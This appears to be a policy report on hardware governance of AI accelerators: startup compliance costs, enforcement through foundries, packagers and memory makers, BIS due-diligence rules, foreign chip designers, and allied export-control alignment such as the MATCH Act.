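Compliance costs have probably favoured large firms in other markets, though the size of the effect varies. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of device waited 34% longer than later entrants, about seven extra months, and that small firms were less likely to be first. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that a published test would help a startup with an unusual chip architecture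 as much as money would.

Europe's data-protection law, in force since 2018, appears to have discouraged new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside suppliers, such as advertising companies, by 15% in the week after enforcement began, and dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones. Cloud companies might treat an uncertified accelerator startup the same way, whatever the certificate cost.

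These comparisons are imperfect because one person can build an app with no budget, while an accelerator startup needs large investors from the beginning. The biggest chip companies' trade association also opposed the Chip Security Act, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them from competitors.

### Time, shared services and money

A longer deadline costs the government nothing and addresses the problem of finished designs. But a two-year extension for startups would also give smugglers two years to buy their chips. Rehman considers the act's periods far too long and wants Commerce to move well ahead of them. Commerce could tie the extension to the design instead. Existing chips would rely on audits, and any design finalised six months or more after the rule would have to include the hardware.

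Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggests a gentler incentive, letting vendors export more chips without a licence if the chips have certified security features. Certification would open after 60 days for location checks and after ten months for throttling, and chips using an already approved mechanism could be certified faster. A startup that missed those dates would sell less abroad but would not have to stop. Faster certification would help a startup most, since it could copy a larger vendor's approved method. Burga also leaves the vendor to prove that its mechanism works, which is reasonable for Nvidia but expensive for a company with a small security team.

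Free components such as Caliptra save design work, but a startup would still bear the cost if adding one delayed production. A free, tested program for answering timing requests would also help, because every vendor needs much the same one.

A common verification service would save a small vendor more. One network of landmarks could check every vendor's chips, and each vendor could pay in proportion to the computing capacity it exported. Someone would have to pay to set it up. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the March bill includes roughly $2.4 million a year for extra BIS staff, which is less than Avellar and Grunewald's lowest estimate for landmarks alone. Private auditors accredited by BIS could also offer a shared inspection service, but they would probably charge by the visit.

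Grants fit one-off hardware costs better than running costs. Giving 15 startups $2 million each would cost $30 million, about the price of 700 Nvidia B300s. Some of that money would go to startups that had raised billions from investors and would have done the work anyway. Commerce could limit this by paying only after a chip passed its test, and by requiring the startup to publish whatever other vendors could reuse. Under the June text, Commerce must develop incentives for adoption across the industry. These could include such grants if Congress provided the money.

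### Exempting small volumes

American product law has several exemptions for small makers. A carmaker that builds no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply for temporary relief from a safety standard if compliance would cause it serious hardship. A toymaker with revenue of up to $1 million can skip some outside testing of a product if it makes no more than 7,500 units, but the toy must still meet the safety limits. The toy rule is the better model for accelerators because it reduces what a small company must do to prove compliance without exempting it from the standard.

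An exemption based on company size would be a mistake, because a small company can supply enough computing power for very large training runs. The usual federal standard counts a semiconductor company as small if it has up to 1,250 employees, and Cerebras had around 400 in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028, for more than $10 billion. If each system needs 30 kilowatts including cooling, that is about 25,000 systems. If the earlier guess about the wafer's speed is right, they would provide about 315,000 H100e, enough for two training runs of Grok 4's size.

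An exemption based on the number of chips also fails, because 5,000 Cerebras wafers could equal 63,000 H100s in computing capacity, while 5,000 Groq chips equal fewer than 2,000. Revenue is a poor measure because it depends on prices, and a startup that rents out its chips earns the money over several years. Total computing capacity avoids these problems, and BIS already uses it in its remote-access rule. The limit in that rule, 12 million TPP or about 750 H100s, would exempt Groq's first 2,000 chips or Cerebras's first 60 wafers.

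The count should include every chip the vendor has ever shipped, except those it can prove were destroyed. An annual limit would let exempt chips accumulate, and a limit on exports alone would miss chips that a domestic buyer later sent abroad. The count should also combine companies under common ownership, and the exemption should end when a large vendor buys the design.

BIS once had a volume exemption that applied its limit to each buyer. It let companies in many foreign countries each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Burga warned that smugglers could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and use the allowance repeatedly. He proposed cutting it to about 200 H100s for chips without certified security features in the riskier countries. BIS removed the exemption in November 2026. A limit applied to each chip designer is harder to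 abuse, because a working accelerator company is much harder to set up than a shell company.

The limit also has to account for how many vendors are exempt. Twenty startups with 750 H100e each would leave 15,000 H100e outside the checks, about 2% of the capacity that smugglers are estimated to have sent to China through 2025. At 8,000 each, they would leave 160,000 H100e, enough for a training run of Grok 4's size.

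Any sharp limit gives companies a reason to stay below it. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some small American companies invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to keep an exemption from costly audit rules. Phasing in the duties would weaken that incentive. Below 12 million TPP, a startup could record serial numbers and report its customers. Above that threshold, it could use audits for chips already sold and add timing checks or a new key in its next design.

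Commerce could probably do this under the June text, which lets mechanisms vary by party according to the risk of diversion. The act's separate waiver would not suit a single startup. To use it, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using the waiver.

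## Enforcing the rule through foundries, packagers and memory suppliers

Startups and large vendors depend on the same few companies to make their chips. A government could require those suppliers to hold back any accelerator whose design lacks a certified governance feature, and to count the accelerators they finish. BIS already makes foundries vet some of their customers and report what those customers order. But suppliers cannot tell whether a chip's location check will work two years later in a country such as Malaysia. A few chip designers also already manage without one or more of the usual suppliers.

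### The suppliers and the chips that avoid them

The market researcher TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and Samsung about 7%. These figures include older chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher, at over 90% in the 2023 estimate. Intel has advanced factories but uses them mainly for its own processors, and it had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator.

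TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for large accelerators, though no equally clear public figure exists for its share. The main alternatives are ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 57% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. Samsung's share has probably grown since.

| Accelerator | Foundry | Memory | Suppliers it avoids |
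|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, AMD MI350X, Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium2 | TSMC | HBM | none |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | Samsung | HBM | TSMC |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC | on the wafer itself | HBM makers |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole, d-Matrix Corsair | TSMC | graphics or mobile memory | HBM makers |
| Groq's first chip | GlobalFoundries | on the chip itself | TSMC, HBM makers |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC, in China | Huawei's own HBM, by its account | all of the above |

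Graphics and mobile memory come from the same three companies, but so many games consoles and phones use these types of memory that no supplier could vet every buyer.

TSMC is the one company whose cooperation could give a regime nearly complete coverage of new chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD designed about 96% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, and TSMC made nearly all of that share. Those designers could not quickly switch foundries, because a chip designed for one foundry's process needs extensive rework before another can make it. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU on a 5-nanometre process costs more than $500 million.

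### From layout file to shipment

A designer gives the foundry a layout file, which describes the shapes to be printed on the silicon. The foundry can see the die's size and which process it uses, but the file does not show what the circuits are for. A root of trust such as Caliptra starts as source code, and in the layout its circuits may be scattered among millions of others. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file, and that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file.

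A certificate could let a foundry confirm that a chip design had been approved without studying the design itself. The laboratory that tested the design would record a fingerprint of the layout file, and the foundry would compute the fingerprint of the file it received. If the two matched, the foundry could start production. Any revision would need a new fingerprint, so the laboratory would have to approve small corrections within days.

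| Step | What the supplier can see | What it could demand | What a false customer could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design hand-over | die size, process, layout | a certificate for that exact file | the real owner and purpose |
| Wafer production | number of wafers | a permit for the volume | what the dies will become |
| Wafer testing | which dies work | a count of good dies | good dies reported as scrap |
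| Packaging | dies and memory stacks in each package | a match with the certified design | a plan to take the package apart |
| Final testing | speed, fuse settings | keys installed under supervision | firmware that the owner loads later |
| Shipment | quantity and delivery address | a named, checked recipient | the next buyer |

Counting sounds simple, but the supplier has to count working chips and not just wafers. A wafer of diameter $d$ holds roughly

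$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

dies of area $A$, where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die the size of an H100's (814 mm²), this gives about 63. A thousand wafers therefore hold 63,000 dies, and if 80% of them work, the designer gets 50,400. A designer that ran its own tests could report that only 70% worked and keep 6,300 chips off the books.

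The regulator would do better to take the count from test machines that the designer does not control. It also needs to monitor rejected dies, because a die with a few faulty circuits can still make a good accelerator. Nvidia sells H100s with 132 of their 144 main processing blocks switched on, which lets it use many imperfect dies.

Memory deliveries provide a second way to count chips. A B200 carries eight stacks of HBM. If memory makers delivered 8.5 million stacks to Nvidia's packagers and Nvidia reported one million B200s, the remaining 500,000 stacks would be enough for another 62,500 chips. Breakage and spare stock would explain some of the difference, but Nvidia would have to account for the rest.

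### Installing keys on the test floor

Attestation depends on a private key that nobody has copied, and the final test is a good time to create it, because a machine is already connected to every chip. The supplier could do it in four steps:

1. The test machine confirms that the chip works.
2. The chip generates a random secret, burns it into its own fuses and outputs only the matching public key.
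3. A sealed signing device on the test floor signs a certificate for that public key and adds one to a counter.
4. The test machine stores the certificate and blows a fuse that closes off the chip's test access.

An inspector could then compare the counter with the number of good chips. Makers of payment-card chips already install keys in audited factories, so the procedure would not be new to the industry.

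If the vendor alone controlled the signing device, it could issue a certificate to a software imitation of a chip. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a second signature from its own device, so a false certificate would need both parties' help.

Supervision would not stop a chip that left the factory without a certificate from computing. The chip would fail every location check, but it could still train a model in a data centre that nobody checks. A limit on training therefore needs either the count as well as the keys, or chips that do not run without a certificate.

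### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, came under suspicion because its order matched the die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to its Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to receive American technology.

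Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million dies. It puts two such dies in each Ascend 910C, which is rated at about 0.8 of an H100, so two million dies could supply nearly 800,000 H100e. That is more than the 660,000 H100e that smugglers are estimated to have moved into China as finished chips through 2025. The actual total from the dies is probably lower, because some fail during packaging and Huawei may overstate its chips' speeds.

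TSMC had the die's layout, its size and the order volume, but these were not enough to show what the die was for. It had the customer's word on that, and the memory that would have made the purpose obvious was added later, elsewhere. BIS's guidance at the time told foundries to be suspicious of a product with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A bare die has no HBM, and BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its speed limits. An outside laboratory found the problem by opening the finished product, which suggests that a regulator should regularly buy and dismantle accelerators, whatever it asks of foundries.

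### The due-diligence rule of January 2025

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under its rule of 16 January 2025, a foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a data-centre accelerator in class 3A090.a, the most strictly controlled. The presumption also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processes use. Unless someone overcomes the presumption, the supplier must treat the chip as controlled. In the original rule there were three ways to overcome it:

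- The designer is "approved", meaning that US agencies have vetted it, or "authorized", meaning that it is based in Taiwan or one of a listed group of mostly allied countries, has no parent in China or another embargoed country, and gives the foundry information to pass to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
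- An approved packager makes the same attestation.

If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028.)

The supplier calculates the transistor count by multiplying each advanced logic die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all such dies in the package. If a process can fit 140 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors correspond to about 214 mm² of silicon, roughly a quarter of the area of an H100 die.

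BIS chose this test because suppliers can verify it without trusting the customer. Adding up the transistors on all the dies in a package closes one obvious gap. A customer might order dies with 25 billion transistors each and say that each will be packaged separately. If it then asks an approved packager to join two of them, the packager will count 50 billion and cannot make the attestation.

The test can miss an accelerator with an unusual design. Groq's first chip has 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM, but its TPP is about 6,000, well above the 4,800 threshold. The chip would still be legally controlled, and Groq would know that. But if a dishonest designer made a similar chip, a packager that checked only the transistor count could attest truthfully and still let it through.

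The Ascend dies would probably have failed, because a Chinese designer could not be authorized and the die appears to have too many transistors to pass. A front company in Taiwan would have had a better chance. For each authorized designer, the foundry has to report on a form whether the company lacks a website, has a phone number with another country's code, or has placed an order too large for a company of its size. A careless shell company would fail, but one with a few hundred thousand dollars could rent an office and hire staff. The question about order size is harder to get around, since a company that wants a million large dies needs a believable reason.

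The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Cerebras. The list of approved packagers had 24. BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, mainly because these lists let most trade continue.

Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report that names each authorized designer's products and the quantity sold. They don't have to report on approved designers, so BIS gets sales figures for small and unfamiliar companies but not for the companies that design nearly all of the world's AI computing capacity. To get a full count, a regime would have to remove that exemption.

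### Later amendments

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) confirms that the rule remained in effect after the change of administration, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers were to apply for approval and keep their authorized status for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 and predicted that the delay would lead to 20 more approved designers. A designer that applied on the new date would lose its authorized status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

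The remote-access rule of November 2026 made the presumption harder to overcome. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers in three groups of countries that BIS considers risky can no longer overcome it with a transistor count and need approved or authorized status instead. The groups include China and Israel, whose designers cannot be authorized, as Holland & Knight point out. An Israeli company may therefore need BIS's approval or a licence before TSMC can deliver even a modest networking chip.

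Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a warning from Nikkei's source that the rule would hit many startups in Asia. The article presents the 16/14-nanometre presumption as new, but the presumption dates from January 2025. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported concern that the change would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, which had used the approved-packager route to process orders from third countries quickly.

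Having foundries check governance features could cause similar disruption. A foundry that faces penalties for a mistake will hold a doubtful shipment before investigating it, and the delay will do the most harm to startups with only one product.

### Using the approved list for governance features

BIS could probably add a governance requirement to this system with few new procedures. One factor it considers when a company applies for the approved list is the company's ability to "guard against both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". Approved companies agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and BIS can suspend or revoke their status. BIS could announce a date after which approval would require a certificate for each new accelerator. Losing approval could hurt a vendor far more than a fine. Its smaller chips might still pass the transistor-count test, but a large accelerator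 would not, so the foundry would have to treat it as controlled unless the vendor qualified as authorized.

The same condition could apply to some in-house accelerators. A Google TPU made in Taiwan may pass from TSMC to a packager or server builder there before it reaches Iowa, and US export law covers such transfers. But the law does not normally control a direct shipment into the United States or a sale between two American companies. Google could avoid the condition by having its chips made at TSMC's plant in Arizona and packaged nearby, once enough capacity exists. Congress would have to regulate manufacture or import to cover those chips.

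### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

BIS's power over memory is more recent. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put HBM on the control list as 3A090.c, which covers any stack with bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. An H100 reads 3,350 GB/s from five stacks of about 120 mm² each, so each stack delivers more than 5 GB/s per square millimetre. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

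The control requires a licence to send loose memory stacks to China, Macau and other embargoed countries. It applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign products made with American tools or software. Once a packager has joined the memory to a processor, the combined product is normally controlled under the rules for the processor.

A false customer could exploit this gap by having HBM packaged with a cheap processor that falls below the thresholds, importing the result legally and removing the memory. In 2025, SemiAnalysis described a suspected case in which the packager used solder weak enough to make removal easy. A memory maker that sold the stacks to an ordinary chip company would have seen nothing wrong. The packager was better placed to notice, since attaching expensive memory to a processor that cannot use it makes little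 sense.

Under a governance regime, a memory maker could refuse to supply HBM for any accelerator without a certificate. This would bind designers who use Samsung's foundry as well as those who use TSMC's, but not Cerebras, Tenstorrent or Groq. The memory check would work best as a backup to a foundry check.

### The fabricator exclusion

The June text of the Chip Security Act makes little use of foundries, packagers or memory suppliers. Under Huizenga's amendment, the act does not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to a company that fabricates a covered chip unless the company also designs that chip. The main duty therefore does not cover TSMC. Intel would have to comply for accelerators it designed, whoever made them, but not for those it made for customers.

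The wording is less clear for other suppliers. A company that only packages a chip may or may not count as one that "fabricates" it. Memory makers usually design their own HBM, so the exclusion would not help them if the act's definition of a covered product includes loose memory.

There is a good case for the exclusion. TSMC doesn't write an accelerator's firmware, hold its signing keys or know where the chip will end up, so it cannot make a location check work. If TSMC were liable for a customer's faulty feature, it would want to inspect competing companies' confidential designs, and it might turn away small customers whose chips were not worth the risk. The designer can fix a fault, and for most accelerators the designer is an American company that Commerce can fine.

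The argument against enforcing the rule only through designers is that there are many of them and some are shell companies, whereas only a few well-known foundries make leading-edge chips. The Commerce Department can fine Nvidia, but a shell company that has already received its chips may have no assets and no real address. The foundry is the last party that can easily stop those chips. Like the television and video recorder mandates, a foundry check would not depend on knowing who will use the product.

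These arguments concern two different duties, which a law could separate. The designer would be responsible for making the feature work, while the foundry would only have to match a certificate with a layout file, count the good chips and refuse any order without a certificate. A foundry that did those things honestly would not be liable if the feature later failed.

The June text leaves some room for this. Commerce can demand information from manufacturers for its record of exported chips, so it could ask TSMC and the packagers for serial numbers and quantities. The amendment also preserves BIS's powers under other export laws, so BIS could still add a certificate to the due-diligence rule. The exclusion limits what Congress orders Commerce to do, and Commerce would have to choose to go further.

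### What supplier checks cannot do

A supplier can confirm that a chip left the factory with a key and a certified design, but not that the owner has kept the firmware up to date, that a landmark server is close enough or that nobody has since copied the key. Manufacturing checks also do not cover chips already in use, including the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. Those chips would need the inspections and timing checks that apply after sale.

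TSMC is in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung do most of their work in South Korea. An American inspector could not inspect a test floor in Hsinchu without Taiwan's consent, and Taiwan would worry about exposing the trade secrets of its most important company. Taiwan and the United States do share some aims, since Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. It would probably be easier to have Taiwanese officials or a jointly accredited laboratory supervise the keys and report totals.

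The US government can also put pressure on TSMC. It ended a waiver that let the company's plant in Nanjing, China, receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences, with effect from 31 December 2025. TechRepublic's *US Tightens Chip Controls, Revokes TSMC’s China Export Privileges* (2025) reports similar steps against Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel facilities in China. The Nanjing plant has only about 3% of TSMC's capacity, so that threat alone would have little influence on the company. TSMC's reliance on American equipment and software elsewhere gives the government much more leverage, but using it against a partner would harm both sides.

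Pressure on suppliers also gives buyers a reason to look for alternatives. CSIS argues that Beijing used earlier export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, and that features tied to American enforcement could also help rivals in Europe and Israel. The second argument is weaker at the manufacturing stage, because a new European or Israeli designer would most likely still need TSMC and one of the three HBM makers. China is the more serious concern, since SMIC already makes Huawei's accelerators and Huawei says it has developed its own HBM. But China was building those alternatives because the United States had cut it off from the best chips and tools. Asking TSMC to check a certificate for customers it can still serve would add much less to that incentive than the existing bans do, as long as honest customers get their chips on time.

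## Bringing in chip designers outside the United States

Independent designers in allied countries account for a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so a rule that left them out in 2026 would lose little coverage. They could matter more later, because buyers who disliked governance features could switch to them if only American vendors had to include those features. The United States can already regulate many of these designers because their foundries use American tools. Agreements with their governments would take longer but would probably be more durable, since one ally is already fighting a US bill that would extend American controls to its companies.

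### The designers and their owners

The table lists the main designers of data-centre accelerators in allied countries as of early 2026. Accelerators with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in class 3A090.a.

| Designer | Country | Owner | Accelerator and foundry | TPP | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | South Korea | independent | RNGD, TSMC | 4,100 | first 4,000 production cards |
| Rebellions | South Korea | independent, with SK companies as investors | Rebel-Quad, Samsung | about 16,000 | early deliveries |
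| Preferred Networks | Japan | independent | MN-Core 2, TSMC | about 6,300 | mostly its own clusters |
| Graphcore | United Kingdom | SoftBank, of Japan | Bow, TSMC | about 5,600 | an older product |
| VSORA | France | independent | Jotunn8, TSMC | about 26,000 | not yet in volume |
| Axelera AI | Netherlands | independent | Europa, chiefly for small servers | about 5,000 | just starting |
| NextSilicon | Israel | independent | Maverick-2, TSMC | unclear | supercomputing centres |
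| Habana Labs | Israel | Intel | Gaudi 3, TSMC | about 29,000 | no reliable count |
| Annapurna Labs | Israel | Amazon | Trainium2, TSMC | 10,700 | 1.4 million chips |

FuriosaAI's 4,000 cards together provide about 1,000 H100e. A 90-day training run of Grok 4's size would need about 155 times that capacity. South Korea relies far more on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and Korean companies.

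American companies own the largest design teams in the table. Amazon bought Annapurna in 2015, and Annapurna's engineers in Israel and the United States design the Trainium chips. Intel bought Habana in 2019. A rule that bound Amazon and Intel would cover the chips these teams design without an agreement with Israel. Graphcore is a harder case. Its owner is Japanese, its engineers are mostly British and its chips are made in Taiwan, so three governments besides the American one have some claim to regulate it.

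SiPearl in France and Fujitsu in Japan are developing server CPUs, which the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes. India has many chip engineers, but they mostly work for foreign companies, and no Indian data-centre accelerator appears to be on sale in volume. The Gulf states matter as buyers and investors. Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm, for example, has invested in Rebellions.

### How US law reaches a Korean chip

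A Korean company that designs a chip in Seoul, has TSMC make it in Taiwan and sells it in Malaysia may need permission from Washington, even if no American company takes part in the sale. The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS treats certain goods made abroad as subject to US export law because American technology helped to produce them. BIS has several versions for different goods and introduced the one for AI chips in October 2022. For FuriosaAI's RNGD, it works like this:

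1. **The chip's class.** The rule covers chips that meet the 3A090 tests. The RNGD does, because of its performance density.
2. **The technology behind it.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of listed American software or technology, such as the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory in which an essential machine is itself a product of American technology. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so nearly anything it makes passes this test. So does anything from Samsung.
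3. **The destination and the buyer.** In the version of October 2023, the rule covered sales to China and a few dozen other countries, and sales anywhere to a company with a parent in China. An ordinary Malaysian buyer was outside it. BIS's rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for Malaysia, which binds FuriosaAI only if it extends to chips made abroad.
4. **The licence.** If the chip passes all three tests, FuriosaAI needs a licence or an exemption before it ships. BIS could then make a governance feature a condition of the licence.
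5. **The penalty.** BIS can fine a company that ships without permission. It can also put the company on the Entity List, which would cut it off from TSMC and from American design software.

The penalties are credible. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle charges that it had shipped foreign-made drives to Huawei in breach of a related version of the rule. Seagate had American operations to protect, whereas a Korean startup with no assets in the United States could ignore a fine, though it would still need a foundry to make more chips.

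The third step is the most likely to leave a gap. The Chip Security Act would not clearly close it, because Huizenga's amendment takes the terms "export" and "reexport" from existing export law and does not say that every accelerator made with American tools is subject to that law. If BIS's list of destinations left out South Korea, FuriosaAI could have TSMC ship cards with no security mechanism to a data centre in Seoul. Nvidia's GPUs also come from Taiwan, and when they go straight to a foreign buyer, US law may apply to them only through the same steps. To treat both companies alike, BIS could extend the rule to all destinations, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced.

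### The Match Act

Congress is considering a different sequence for chipmaking equipment. Under the Match Act, the United States would first press allies to restrict sales to China as strictly as it does, and would extend its own controls only if the talks failed. The main targets are the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The bill addresses a difference between American and allied rules. American toolmakers may not service their machines in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The original bill would have barred sales of two kinds of equipment to all of China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, its sponsors later dropped one and kept immersion lithography, which the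 Chinese foundry SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips.

The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the later House amendment that Michael Baumgartner, the House bill's sponsor, offered in June. The dates apply if the president signs the law on 31 December 2026.

| | Senate bill, 13 April 2026 | House amendment, 16 June 2026 |
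|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and Chinese factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, to 30 May 2027 | 240 days, to 28 August 2027 |
| One extension | up to 90 days, to 28 August | up to 60 days, to 27 October |
| Servicing at listed factories | licence, which the US would normally refuse | licence |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

If an ally did not act in time, Commerce would have to claim jurisdiction over the ally's equipment. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a lead sponsor, says Commerce would do this through the foreign direct product rule. Both texts go further than the rule for AI chips, because they also cover a foreign machine with any American content, or one containing a chip presumed to come from American tools or software, which describes nearly every modern machine. The United States could lift its controls once the ally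 adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that by November the Senate's defence bill contained the act, and that administration officials had given technical advice on it without endorsing it. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package with a softer rule on servicing, under which ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright. The final text could still use either version's deadlines.

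Allied opposition is already strong. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the US bill on chipmaking tools "will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% the year before. Its chief financial officer argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. According to ChinaTalk, most of the engineers at ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese sites are Chinese and could keep servicing the machines if the companies left.

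A similar law for accelerators would cost allies less in one way, because FuriosaAI could keep its customers if it added the feature. But to comply with the Match Act, a government only needs to refuse certain sales to a few rival countries. Under a governance regime, it would need to keep checking chips in friendly countries for years, which takes laboratories, inspectors and landmark servers. Eight months might be enough to pass a regulation but not to certify a chip, so the first version would have to accept audits instead.

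### Matching national laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing forum for aligning export controls, is poorly suited to this task. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each state then controls under its own law. Changes to the lists need the consent of every member, including Russia. South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and nearly all EU countries belong, but Taiwan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates do not. Israel is not a member either, but it follows the lists. The lists have no equivalent to 3A090, the American class for AI chips.

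Smaller groups of countries have moved faster. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan's rules took effect about six months later, in July, and the Dutch rules about seven months later, in September. At that pace, the Senate's 150 days would be too short even if an ally agreed on the first day, and the House's 240 days would leave about a month for negotiation.

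BIS has also rewarded countries that match its controls. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but left South Korea, Taiwan and Israel covered. It could offer similar exemptions for accelerators. If South Korea required the same checks on exported chips, BIS could stop requiring FuriosaAI to get a licence and leave enforcement to the South Korean government.

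South Korea would need to amend its law to define the chips, impose a duty on the designer or exporter, and create a power to check the chips after they reach Malaysia. The definition is easy to copy from 3A090. Checking the chips is harder, because Korean inspectors have no authority in Malaysia. They would have to rely on the sales contract or on Malaysia's cooperation, as American inspectors do.

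Export laws would not cover chips used domestically, so a coalition that wanted to limit training runs would also need each member to regulate its own data centres.

### Recognising each other's certificates

If South Korea and the United States both required a tested feature, FuriosaAI might have to pay for two evaluations of the same chip. Mutual recognition would avoid this, because each government would accept the other's certificates. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has more than 30 member countries, already does this for general security products. Some members, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and India, issue certificates, while others, such as Israel and the United Kingdom, only accept them. Members periodically check one another's certification bodies.

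A Korean laboratory would test the RNGD against a shared protection profile, and the Korean certification body would issue the certificate. BIS would then add the tested firmware to its approved list without repeating the work, though it could still have an American laboratory test a few cards.

The existing arrangement may not cover the level of security that chips need. Members automatically recognise ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, and certificates up to EAL4 only if an international group of experts has written the profile and the members have endorsed it. An EAL4 evaluation normally tests against attackers at the AVA_VAN.3 level, who are much weaker than the well-funded state attackers that AVA_VAN.5 is meant for. An EAL4 profile might be enough for a location check aimed at smugglers. For stronger protection, the coalition would need its own agreement, like the one some European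 countries once had for smart cards.

Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member, so its laboratories would need a separate arrangement. A government can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds. The United States would probably want to keep that right for chips that could be used in weapons programmes, and its partners might too.

### Market access in return for adoption

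The United States could also reward foreign designers for adopting the feature through the conditional export controls that Burga proposes for certified chips. He cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. BIS has tried something similar with AI chips in a programme for approved foreign data centres. To get access, operators had to be able to show that chips had not left the country, and BIS named timing checks as one possible method.

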